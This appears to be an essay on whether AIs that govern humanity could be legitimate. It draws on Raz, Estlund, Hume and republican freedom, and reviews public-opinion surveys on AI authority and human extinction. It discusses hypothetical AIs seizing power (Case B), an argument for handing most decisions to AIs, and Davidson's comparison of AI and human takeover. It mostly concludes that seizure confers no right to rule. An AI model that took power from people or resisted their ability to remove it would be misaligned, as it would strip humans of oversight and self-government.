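The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based authority on what it does for the people subject to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes his *normal justification thesis* in full. According to the thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably do better at what she already has reason to do if she treated the first person's orders as binding than if she decided for herself. Her reasons include her duties to others as well as her own interests. An order also replaces her judgement instead of merely adding to her other considerations, since she gains nothing from a better judge if she overrules him whenever she disagrees.

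Machines already have authority of this kind over pilots. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The airliner's warning system told its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew obeyed the controller and hit the cargo plane, whose own system had told its pilots to descend, and 71 people died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the warning system when the two conflict. Pilots already have every reason to avoid collisions, and they do better at it if they obey the system without stopping to argue.

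Raz added a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board. If deciding the matter were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her, even if it judged better than she did. Raz also held that meeting both conditions is not always enough to establish authority.

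The AIs in Cases A and B are equally competent, so Raz's main test gives the same answer for both. If people do better by following them, they have authority, whether or not they seized power. But Raz thought authority could vary by person and subject. A government might have authority over most people about the safety of medicines, but none over an expert pharmacologist. His test would therefore give AIs authority over particular people in particular matters, rather than over everyone in everything at once. If they became better than everyone at everything, though, their authority would cover nearly the whole of life, except for decisions that it is more important for us to make ourselves than to get right. Whether humans should go on governing themselves looks like one of those decisions.

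Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can, partly because it may be vague whether an authority has improved their decisions. That problem would be much worse for some AI decisions than for others. We can check a warning system by counting collisions, but we have no similar record for checking an AI's instructions about what to do with a galaxy.

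Elections are another difficulty for the test. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. For instance, the losing candidate might have governed better, so that everyone would do better by obeying her, but she still has no right to issue orders. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz acknowledged that many people found his account too thin. Some critics thought that rulers also need a special connection with the people they rule, and he considered whether consent or membership of a community might supply it. The AIs in Case B lack consent, and it is doubtful whether they are members of the community.

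### The case for handing over the largest decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the boldest outcome argument for AI rule. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go. The essay argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a world that AI is changing. It also argues that they should keep thinking about morality instead of preserving our present opinions, because nearly every past society did things that now appal us and ours is probably no exception.

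The essay compares three futures. In the best, AIs have found the correct moral theory, if there is one, and act on it. In the second, they act on a compromise between reasonable theories. In the third, nobody uses a moral theory to guide civilisation, much as now, and Bentham's Bulldog expects this outcome under human control. The author guesses that each future has less than a tenth of the value of the one before, which would make the third worth less than 1% of the best. No calculation supports these figures, but they explain why the author considers the loss of human self-government so small.

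Bentham's Bulldog has several answers to the complaint that a handover would disenfranchise humans. We already stop children from voting, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop, so democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Taking away one person's vote would also be justified if it prevented a war that would wipe out a continent. In future there might be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, a figure the essay takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and warns against reading too literally. If AIs would look after those minds better than we would, billions of beings would benefit for every human who lost a vote.

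It probably would be worth it, but that doesn't give anyone a right to rule. If you break into a closed pharmacy to save a dying child, you have done the right thing, but you still owe the pharmacist for the door, and you don't own the pharmacy. The cancer example is also less helpful than it seems, because each patient can refuse a drug even though the public doesn't choose which drugs scientists develop.

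People also disagree about which outcomes are good. One theory the essay mentions, *totalism*, judges a population by its total welfare, so a vast number of barely happy lives could be the best possible world. The *critical-level* theory says that adding a life makes things better only if that life is happy enough, so the same world could be worse than one with no people. We therefore can't choose a ruler by results without first choosing a theory to measure them by. Bentham's Bulldog would let the AIs find out which theory is true and, if none is, have them act as a parliament would, with seats for each theory in proportion to the share of humans who would accept it after ideal reflection. In that case, even this argument from outcomes relies on a kind of hypothetical vote.

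The essay also proposes a good deal of ordinary procedure. The AIs should first prove themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company. Governments might require the leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan. If the handover came early, humans should have a legal way to take power back, comparable to a constitutional convention. Bentham's Bulldog wants these safeguards because they make mistakes less likely, but someone who cared about process for its own sake could welcome them all. The AIs in Case B skipped every safeguard, which would be a good reason to worry right after the seizure. On a pure outcome view, that worry would fade as the AIs turned out to govern well.

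### Less bad than a dictator

Tom Davidson's Forethought article *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a random human would. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these were advantageous, whereas companies can train AIs to be kind and monitor them much more closely. But the comparison should be between the kinds of human and AI that would take over the world, rather than average ones. Such a human is likely to be self-obsessed and may be vengeful or sadistic.

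An AI that seizes power is also worse than the average AI. We know less about what AIs will value than about what people value, so the ones that seize power might want something very strange. Davidson is only moderately worried by this, because he thinks whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom, and less on what it would do with the world afterwards. An AI takeover would show that its makers had failed to teach it restraint, but they might still have succeeded in giving it good aims. He worries more about how companies will train future AIs, since much of that training may consist of automated tasks that reward getting things done, with kindness a small part. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

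He may be right, and the conclusion could matter a great deal to anyone deciding which danger to work on. But it doesn't make the AI's rule legitimate, and the article never claims that it does. Preferring one usurper to another doesn't give either a right to rule. The comparison also leaves out the futures in which nobody takes over. If a dictator was about to win and an AI could stop him only by taking power itself, it might be right to do so, as a neighbour may break down your door to stop a murder. But the AI wouldn't then be entitled to keep power, just as the neighbour wouldn't be entitled to stay in your house.

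Davidson's point about restraint makes Case B look odd, because its AIs are supposed to have human values, and most people's values include some reluctance to overthrow governments. Someone who judges by results can use this to explain why we recoil from B, since seizing power is evidence about the AIs' character, and so about how they will rule. But three centuries of excellent government would outweigh that evidence by showing that the AIs were safe, and the explanation would no longer apply.

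### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund stated the main objection to rule by the wise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He called it a fallacy to infer that someone who knows the answer has the right to impose it.

In 1993, surgeons wanted to amputate the gangrenous leg of a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England. One of them thought he was 85% likely to die without the operation. The patient had schizophrenia and believed that he was a great doctor. The High Court found that he nevertheless understood the choice, and ruled that nobody could operate without his consent. The surgeons' knowledge entitled them only to advise him. The patient survived, but the ruling would have been just as sound if he had died.

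Another of Estlund's reasons for distrusting rule by experts is that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A devout woman may think that nobody without faith in God can be wise about how to live, and that an AI can't have faith. She could accept that the AI is better than she is at physics, medicine and law, and still have no reason she could recognise to obey it on how to bring up her children.

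An outcome theorist has a good answer to the hospital case. The patient was risking his own life, but voters make decisions for everybody, including children, foreigners and animals. Estlund's question therefore applies to voters too. If a wise AI may not rule me just because it knows better, it is hard to see why my neighbours may rule me when they know less. The usual reply is that nobody in a democracy is boss, because each citizen has an equal vote. This is a reason to prefer elections to rule by a superior class, whether of philosophers or machines, but it may be little comfort to people who suffer from the voters' mistakes.

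Estlund thought that refusing someone's authority doesn't always free you from it. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured after a plane crash. The passenger has a duty to obey even if he rejects her authority, because it would be wrong of him to reject it. Perhaps humanity would likewise be wrong to refuse AI rulers who could prevent its wars. But the flight attendant's authority lasts only until the ambulances arrive, so the example might support putting AIs in charge during an emergency, but it gives much less support to an AI government with no end date.

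### A kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that we shouldn't want even that outcome. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) examines his argument in detail. Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's *republican* theory of freedom, which holds that you are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in your choices and you have no control over how they use it, even if they never do. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still unfree, because the rider can pick up the reins at any moment.

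A friendly superintelligence would be in the rider's position, even if it consulted us about everything and always did as we asked. Citizens can in the end overthrow a government that stops listening to them. Sparrow doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence, so our freedom would last only as long as its goodwill.

This counts against Case A as well as Case B. The humans in Case A are supposed to be free, but in Pettit's sense they are free only if they could still make the AIs stop. The open invitation doesn't make them free, since a man who sells himself to a kind master is still a slave. The legal route back to human control that Bentham's Bulldog suggests would help if it worked even against the AIs' wishes. Otherwise, humans would again be relying on the AIs' goodwill. Sparrow's objection is therefore about whether people can still control the AIs that rule them, not how the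 AIs came to power or how well they treat people.

Morgan Luck replies that the same argument would show that we should hope there is no God. God could interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and nobody could vote him out. Yet many people, including some nonbelievers, would be glad if a perfectly good God existed. Luck then imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. The attack goes ahead if their AI can't act against human interests, but an AI with that power stops it. The second AI dominates humanity, but it is the better one to have. Luck concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as we can be under a power that interferes only when that is right.

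Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because taking that power away would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. He doesn't claim that adults are like children, and he isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

Luck's story about the aliens is convincing, but it is only about preventing a massacre. The aliens have a right not to be attacked, and anybody who can defend them may do so. That would justify an AI with the power to stop atrocities, much as we want a police force that can stop murderers, but not one that could also overrule us about schools and taxes. Some people accept the conclusion about God that Luck finds surprising. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in 1997 that he didn't want there to be a God. And believers usually think God made the world, so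 he never had to take it from anyone.

### What time does to a conquest

History poses a serious problem for the process view. Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the Revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries admired as government by consent, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that hardly any government had it. If legitimacy required a just history, hardly anyone would ever have had a duty to obey their government.

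He also didn't think that living quietly under a government amounts to consent. A man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't agree to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea. The AIs in Case B might try to do better by inviting objections and treating silence as agreement. An example from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to them. When the chairman of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it, but their silence wouldn't commit them to anything if a window washer swung in and made the same proposal.

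Hume's history is a problem for Case A too. He added that if we trace any land or house back far enough, we find that someone acquired it by fraud or injustice. Humans might then have no clean title to pass on to the AIs, just as a thief has no title to pass on to whoever buys a stolen bicycle. A defender of the process view can answer that the people in Case A are giving away their own right to govern themselves, which they didn't get from any king. On this view the invitation can still be legitimate, but most existing governments have no title to rule. Some philosophers accept this, including A. John Simmons, who thinks states need their subjects' consent and rarely have it.

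Hume concluded instead that a government with a bad origin can become legitimate over time. In *Of the objects of allegiance*, in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that a man soon feels he has a right to a horse or a suit of clothes, but that a century is scarcely enough to establish a new government. People get used to a ruler sooner if he is adding to powers he already has. The kings of France had been absolute for only about two reigns, and the French already found it absurd to talk of their liberties. If Hume is right, people would accept the AIs in Case C, who gain power gradually, much sooner than the AIs in Case B. Rulers can even gain a right from their successors. Hume thought Julius Caesar and Sulla had equally bad claims to rule, but people regard Caesar as the first Roman emperor and Sulla as a tyrant because emperors followed Caesar.

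Hume also argued that people are right to forget in this way. Everyone needs some government, but people will never agree on which would be best, so they do better to keep the one they are used to than to fight over a replacement. For the same reason, he thought possession should count for more with governments than with property, since returning a stolen kingdom usually means a war, while a court can return a stolen horse without much trouble.

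That argument gives the people in Case B a reason not to rebel, but it gives the AIs no reason to stay in power. They could hand power back quickly and without bloodshed, and a ruler can't defend his position by pointing to a war that he would start if anyone tried to remove him. At most, the AIs could say that people had come to depend on them and that human officials would need years to learn the work, which would justify returning power slowly.

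Conquerors also die. A century into a dynasty, the ruler took no part in the conquest and may never have known another life. The AIs that seized power in Case B might still be in office three hundred years later, with perfect memories of how they did it, which would make it much harder to feel that the seizure mattered less with time.

Hume's standard of proof suits AIs even less. He believed that general opinion is the final authority on moral questions, so a power that everyone has long regarded as rightful is rightful. But he was thinking of governments that had limited control over what their subjects thought, and persuasive AIs could produce the opinion that is supposed to justify their rule. Hume himself denied that a lack of protest shows consent. He imagined a usurper who keeps such good order for ten or twelve years that nobody even murmurs, although the people hate what he did.

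Hawaii shows that a government can become widely accepted over a century without gaining the right to rule. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliuokalani, while marines from an American warship stood in the streets. In 1897 more than 21,000 Native Hawaiians, over half their population, signed petitions against joining the United States, but it annexed the islands the next year. In 1959, 94% of voters chose statehood, but the ballot didn't offer independence, and by then Native Hawaiians were a small minority. In 1993 Congress apologised for the overthrow and acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly given up their claims to sovereignty.

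Few people in Hawaii doubt that they should obey its traffic laws. Over time, they have built their lives around the present arrangement, and they would be worse off if everybody ignored it. That gives them reasons to obey beyond habit, but it doesn't settle what the United States owes the people it took the islands from. Likewise, after a century in Case B, humans might have good reasons to obey the AIs' laws even though the AIs still owed them a free choice about who should make future ones. A late vote in which most of the voters were AIs would not settle what the AIs owed, for the same reason that the 1959 vote didn't settle what the United States owed.

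### Mixed views

Part of the disagreement arises because "legitimacy" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates being justified in making and enforcing rules, being able to create duties for other people, and having a right to rule that others must respect. The AIs in Case B could be justified in enforcing rules without having a right to rule. An occupying army is in a similar position under the law of war. It must keep order and, where it can, respect the laws already in force, but this doesn't make it the country's rightful government. Immediately after the seizure in Case B, people should still stop at red lights, and the AIs should keep the hospitals open and start organising a vote.

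Simmons uses an example similar to Case B against people who judge states only by what they achieve. One state annexes part of another without asking anybody, and then governs it justly. Most of us feel that the annexation was still wrong. His opponents reply that real annexations nearly always bring injustice and violence, and that we may be reacting to those without noticing. The same could be true of Case B, since nobody has ever seen good people carry out a harmless coup. But the feeling that the AIs in Case B acted wrongly doesn't go away when we remind ourselves that they are kind, which suggests that it isn't only an expectation of harm.

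The political philosopher Anna Stilz agrees with Simmons that something is missing in the annexed territory, but she thinks it is institutions that reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them, rather than consent. Without such institutions, large parts of people's lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their control, however good the services are. In her view, the state may still override the wishes of those who reject the basic requirements of justice. Her test has an advantage over a single invitation because its result can change over time. AIs that seized power might pass it one day, if people came to see the institutions as their own, and AIs that humans had invited might stop passing it. The encyclopedia's objection is that her view may not differ much from the outcome view in practice, if the only people entitled to reject a government are those it treats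 unjustly.

Estlund combines the two considerations in another way. Fairness can't be all that matters, because tossing a coin gives everybody's opinion the same weight, and we wouldn't want to settle murder trials that way. We accept jury verdicts because people with very different beliefs can accept the procedure, and because it does better than chance. Even when a jury wrongly acquits a man, the acquittal stands, and someone who knows he is guilty may not punish him privately. AIs could make such procedures more accurate by checking evidence or advising voters, while humans still made the decisions.

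The table compares the process-only and outcome-only views with a simple mixed view, which requires that a successor start fairly, behave decently and be removable by humans.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fair process | Case A. Process view: legitimate. Outcome view: legitimate. Mixed view: legitimate while humans can still withdraw the invitation. | Invited AIs that govern badly. Process view: legitimate unless they break the terms of the invitation. Outcome view: not legitimate. Mixed view: legitimate at first, but humans may now remove them. |
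| Unfair process | Case B. Process view: not legitimate. Outcome view: legitimate. Mixed view: they may keep order for now, but must offer a free vote. | Uninvited AIs that govern badly. Not legitimate on any of the three views. |

The pure process view and the pure outcome view disagree about invited AIs that govern badly and uninvited AIs that govern well. The first disagreement is easier to settle, because a sensible invitation would include conditions the AIs had to meet to keep their position. If humans forgot to include them, few people would insist that humans had to accept bad government forever.

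Case B is harder. Suppose its AIs offer a free vote after fifty years, with human government as a real alternative. If people choose the AIs, the seizure was still wrong, but the AIs now have the invitation they should have waited for. If people choose human government, the process view and the mixed view both require the AIs to give up power. An outcome theorist may still think the AIs should stay in power, because without them there will be more wars and worse hospitals. But some of these voters will remember both kinds of government and will have decided that they would rather make their own mistakes, which is the kind of choice Raz's second condition was meant for.

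## What people say when asked

Nobody has held a vote like the one in Case B, and pollsters don't seem to have asked people whether they would accept AIs as humanity's successors. Pollsters have asked which jobs AI should do and how bad it would be if humanity died out. The answers are evidence only about perceived legitimacy.

The nearest result comes from a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, which Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) cite in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. In that survey, 71% of Americans said that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment, and 85% said that AIs should remain subservient to humans, so at least 56% said both. AIs that led civilisation could hardly be subservient, so most of these people would probably reject even Case A. But they were responding to a general statement, not to a description of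 AIs that shared their values and came by invitation.

### AI in positions of authority

Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 589 Americans, a sample that matched the population by age, sex and party. Each participant rated 12 items from a list of 100 things people might do with AI or to it, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people judged each item. None of the items concerned succession, but several involved giving an AI some of the powers of a government.

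| What the AI would do | Average rating (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | 1.31 |
| Set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |
| Decide asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 |
| Draft new policies | 2.62 |
| Judge small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 |
| Manage and oversee elections | 2.99 |
| Run electricity and water systems | 3.51 |
| Decide who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 |
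| Issue traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 |
| Coordinate the emergency response to natural disasters | 4.41 |

Only the last of these is above neutral. Using AI to monitor public spaces for crime scored 4.35, so people objected less to being watched by an AI than to being judged by one. Letting an AI decide how you vote scored 2.11, lower than letting it draft the policies. That fits Raz's idea that making some decisions oneself matters more than getting them right.

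The participants also ticked which of five descriptions applied to each item: that it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability. The shares of people who ticked each description predicted the average ratings very well, accounting for 91% of the variation across the 100 items. For the 40 items about what organisations do with AI, the formula was

predicted rating = 5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*

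where *R*, *B*, *D*, *U* and *A* are the shares who called the item risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and bad for accountability. For the AI judge in small claims, the shares were 0.68, 0.26, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.67. The formula gives 2.54, close to the actual 2.64.

Unnaturalness and dishonesty had the largest effects on these ratings. Benefit was the strongest predictor for personal uses of AI, but for organisations its effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This suggests that promising good results may not win the public over to AI government. Even if everybody agreed that the AI judge would benefit someone, its rating under the formula would rise only to about 3.3. If nobody thought it unnatural, the rating would be about 3.8, still just below neutral.

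These calculations support only limited conclusions. The formula describes how existing opinions vary between uses, and it may not predict what would happen if opinion about one use changed. The same people supplied both the ratings and the ticks, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI judge may have ticked every bad description for that reason. Eriksson and colleagues tried to correct for this by averaging the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The five descriptions then accounted for only 47% of the variation.

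Another poll suggests more directly that accuracy isn't enough. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who they would want to read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% wanted a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Many of the 81% may have thought that two opinions are safer than one, which is often true. But the 14% chose the reader they had just heard was less accurate. TechSpot reported a Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults in which 15% said they would be willing to work for an AI boss.

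People also seem to prefer mixed arrangements in politics. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by the two together. Participants separately rated *input legitimacy* (whether citizens' wishes shape the decisions), *throughput legitimacy* (the process of deciding) and *output legitimacy* (the results). They considered the existing system, in which politicians decide alone, the most democratic in its input. On process and results, they rated politicians working with AI no differently from politicians working alone, but they tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The experiment took place before most people had used a chatbot, so the comparison between the three arrangements is now more informative than the scores themselves.

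In a 2024 study cited in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), more than 60% of the sample said they would approve of a system in which AI had 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians had 75%. If decisions went by simple majority, the AI would decide whenever the politicians were split more evenly than two to one (50 points to 25). People who approve of the 25% may not have thought about that, and the same could happen with many of the small delegations in Case C.

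Voters have been less enthusiastic about AI politicians than survey respondents have. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes AI candidates and representatives in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan that attracted press coverage but few votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support from one election to the next and won only 516 votes in 2022. Fringe candidates usually lose, so these results are weak evidence about attitudes to AI.

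People can distrust human government without wanting an AI one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 people considered scenarios about tax, welfare and bail decisions, some involving only human officials and others involving AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in their government averaged only 3.0, while their agreement that anonymous forces beyond their control made the decisions that affected their lives averaged 5.1. Yet 49% of the answers favoured less AI in government and only 19% favoured more. About four-fifths of the answers came from scenarios with AI, which may have made people feel more powerless than usual.

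The wish to keep humans in charge extends beyond America and Europe. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between packages of rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulation. They generally put safety before innovation and preferred public authorities to companies regulating themselves. Someone could want strict rules now and still welcome AI leadership later, but these people clearly don't think AI companies should settle the matter.

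### How bad it would be if humanity ended

Replacement would mean human extinction, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied how people judge that in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In a first study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. The main experiments tested whether people think extinction is *uniquely* bad, using a comparison devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who cares mostly about the victims should choose it, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's future should choose the second.

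Schubert and colleagues tested 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, giving different groups different versions. The table shows how many of those who gave the obvious ranking thought the last 20% mattered more.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
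| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version is the closest to a peaceful replacement, since nobody dies early. About half of the British participants thought the loss of the last fertile people was worse than the loss of the first 80%, though among Americans the increase over the first version was small enough to be chance. But the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to Shiller's plan, because nothing replaces the humans in any version. The utopia is also a human one. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent a utopia might be content if AIs had the utopia instead, or might think that made extinction worse.

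Later work has come closer to separating these views. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare two histories. In one, a million people are alive at a time for 300,000 years; in the other, a billion are alive at a time for 300 years. Both contain 300 billion years of human life, and participants were asked to assume that people were equally happy in both. Participants preferred the longer history, so they seem to want humanity to continue for reasons other than the amount of happiness it contains, which is the kind of attachment Cohen defended. The abstract gives no sample size, and the researchers had not yet tested their suggestion that a long future makes people's own lives feel more meaningful.

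*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%.

Polls about fear of AI are more common but less useful here. In 2023, 48% of Americans surveyed agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). Two years later, two-thirds of 2,000 adults in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, thought AI was likely to do humanity significant harm without proper safeguards. These answers show that many people expect harm, but not whether they think AIs that did no harm could be legitimate rulers. A person could be unafraid of AI and still believe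 it had no right to govern.

### What experts argue about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined the sources of disagreement about AI risk. They used language models to extract the separate premises in arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The researchers then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and find the premises on which each pair disagreed.

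For existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. For instance, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues summarise the wider dispute as one between people who think AI's makers can design it to be safe and people who think its behaviour emerges in ways nobody foresees.

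If that is right, much of the public argument about AI risk leaves out succession, because both sides assume that humans should stay. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every forecast and still not know whether AIs that took over could be heirs. The podcast's debate about AI companions is a better parallel, because guests disagreed partly about what counts as a real relationship. About a third of their disagreements concerned values, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Someone who denies that a chatbot can be a friend won't change her mind on hearing that it reduces loneliness, and hearing that AI rulers had reduced crime might not persuade her that they were legitimate heirs.

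### How easily the answers change

In the British experiment on extinction, a few sentences about a happy future raised the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 77%. Among 196 Oxford students, the same sentences raised it from 37% to 77%. Schubert and colleagues warn that the lower figures may not be people's considered views, partly because participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the higher figures come from people who had just read a glowing description of the future. A pollster could probably raise public approval of AI successors in the same way, by choosing a favourable description.

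Answers depend on who is asked as well as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. On average, the audience put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the survey asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so we can't tell which one respondents had in mind.

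Experience with AI might also change people's minds. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had used AI more were more accepting of it, although the correlation was modest (0.22, so experience accounts for about 5% of the differences between people). People with experience of a particular use also tended to find it less unnatural, and unnaturalness was the main objection to AI in organisations. Acceptance could therefore grow one familiar use at a time, much as power does in Case C. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, which may explain the correlation. And according to TechSpot's report on the Quinnipiac survey, opinions of AI became more negative even as the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27%.

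In a canvass of experts by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), 56% expected AI eventually to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and many wrote that most people would accept this passively. Passive acceptance is hard to interpret in a poll. Someone might say AI rule is fine because she thinks nothing can be done about it. She isn't reporting a belief that the AIs have a right to rule, which legitimacy in Weber's sense requires.

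AIs may also influence the answers, even without planning to, since they already persuade people better than expert humans do. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit describes a kind of natural selection among the characters that chatbots play. Without moderation, the characters that spread are the ones that persuade users to look after them, often by claiming to be conscious or by talking about a partnership between humans and AI. Companies instead select for characters that seem harmless and content to serve. Kulveit isn't sure what the combined effect will be. But people who talk to AIs every day may get their idea of what an AI deserves partly from a company's decision about how its product should talk.

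### Whether discomfort explains successionism

Kulveit mainly discusses why humans adopt successionism. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs produce a similar strain, which people feel as discomfort. An idea that relieves this discomfort can spread whether or not it is true.

Kulveit thinks people who build AI have plenty of such strain. They know the arguments that AI might be catastrophic, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will surpass the abilities they are proud of. Most of them have also learned from the last few centuries that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this technology might end it. Successionism relieves all of this. If AIs are our worthy children, then engineers are helping to create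 something wonderful, and being surpassed is what every good parent hopes for. He expects the strain, and so the appeal of the idea, to be greatest among the people closest to the work and to grow as AI improves.

Researchers could test this by asking staff at AI companies and engineers in other industries the same questions every year. A difference between the groups wouldn't be conclusive, because people who already liked the idea of successors might be more likely to take jobs in AI. Kulveit also lists other beliefs that would relieve the strain, such as that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and he considers these more common than successionism. His theory therefore explains why AI engineers would want a comforting belief, but not why some of them choose successionism.

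Several readers objected that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. A man who believes his wife loves him because he couldn't bear the alternative may still be right. One reader called it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and said someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of the appeal of that worry is the feeling of knowing a momentous secret. Another reader wondered whether being nearly certain of doom might itself be comfortable, since more bad news would hardly hurt and nobody would be to blame for failing to prevent the catastrophe.

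Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in doom. But he thinks successionism especially needs explaining, because it doesn't help anyone predict events or cooperate, and almost no philosophers endorse it. He argues that questions about what is ultimately valuable are so hard that people can find an impressive argument for nearly any answer, and they tend to pick one that suits what they already believe. Shiller is one of the few philosophers who do endorse successionism, and his argument for replacement is no weaker because it might appeal to an anxious engineer. Kulveit accepts that showing successionism is false takes separate arguments.

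If his explanation is right, engineers at AI companies would come to favour succession whether or not it was a good idea, so their support is weak evidence for it, even though they are well informed. We should be equally cautious about the majority who oppose succession. Most people want their children to inherit the world, and it is comforting to believe that they should, so a large vote for keeping humans in charge would show what people want, but not that they had considered the alternative.
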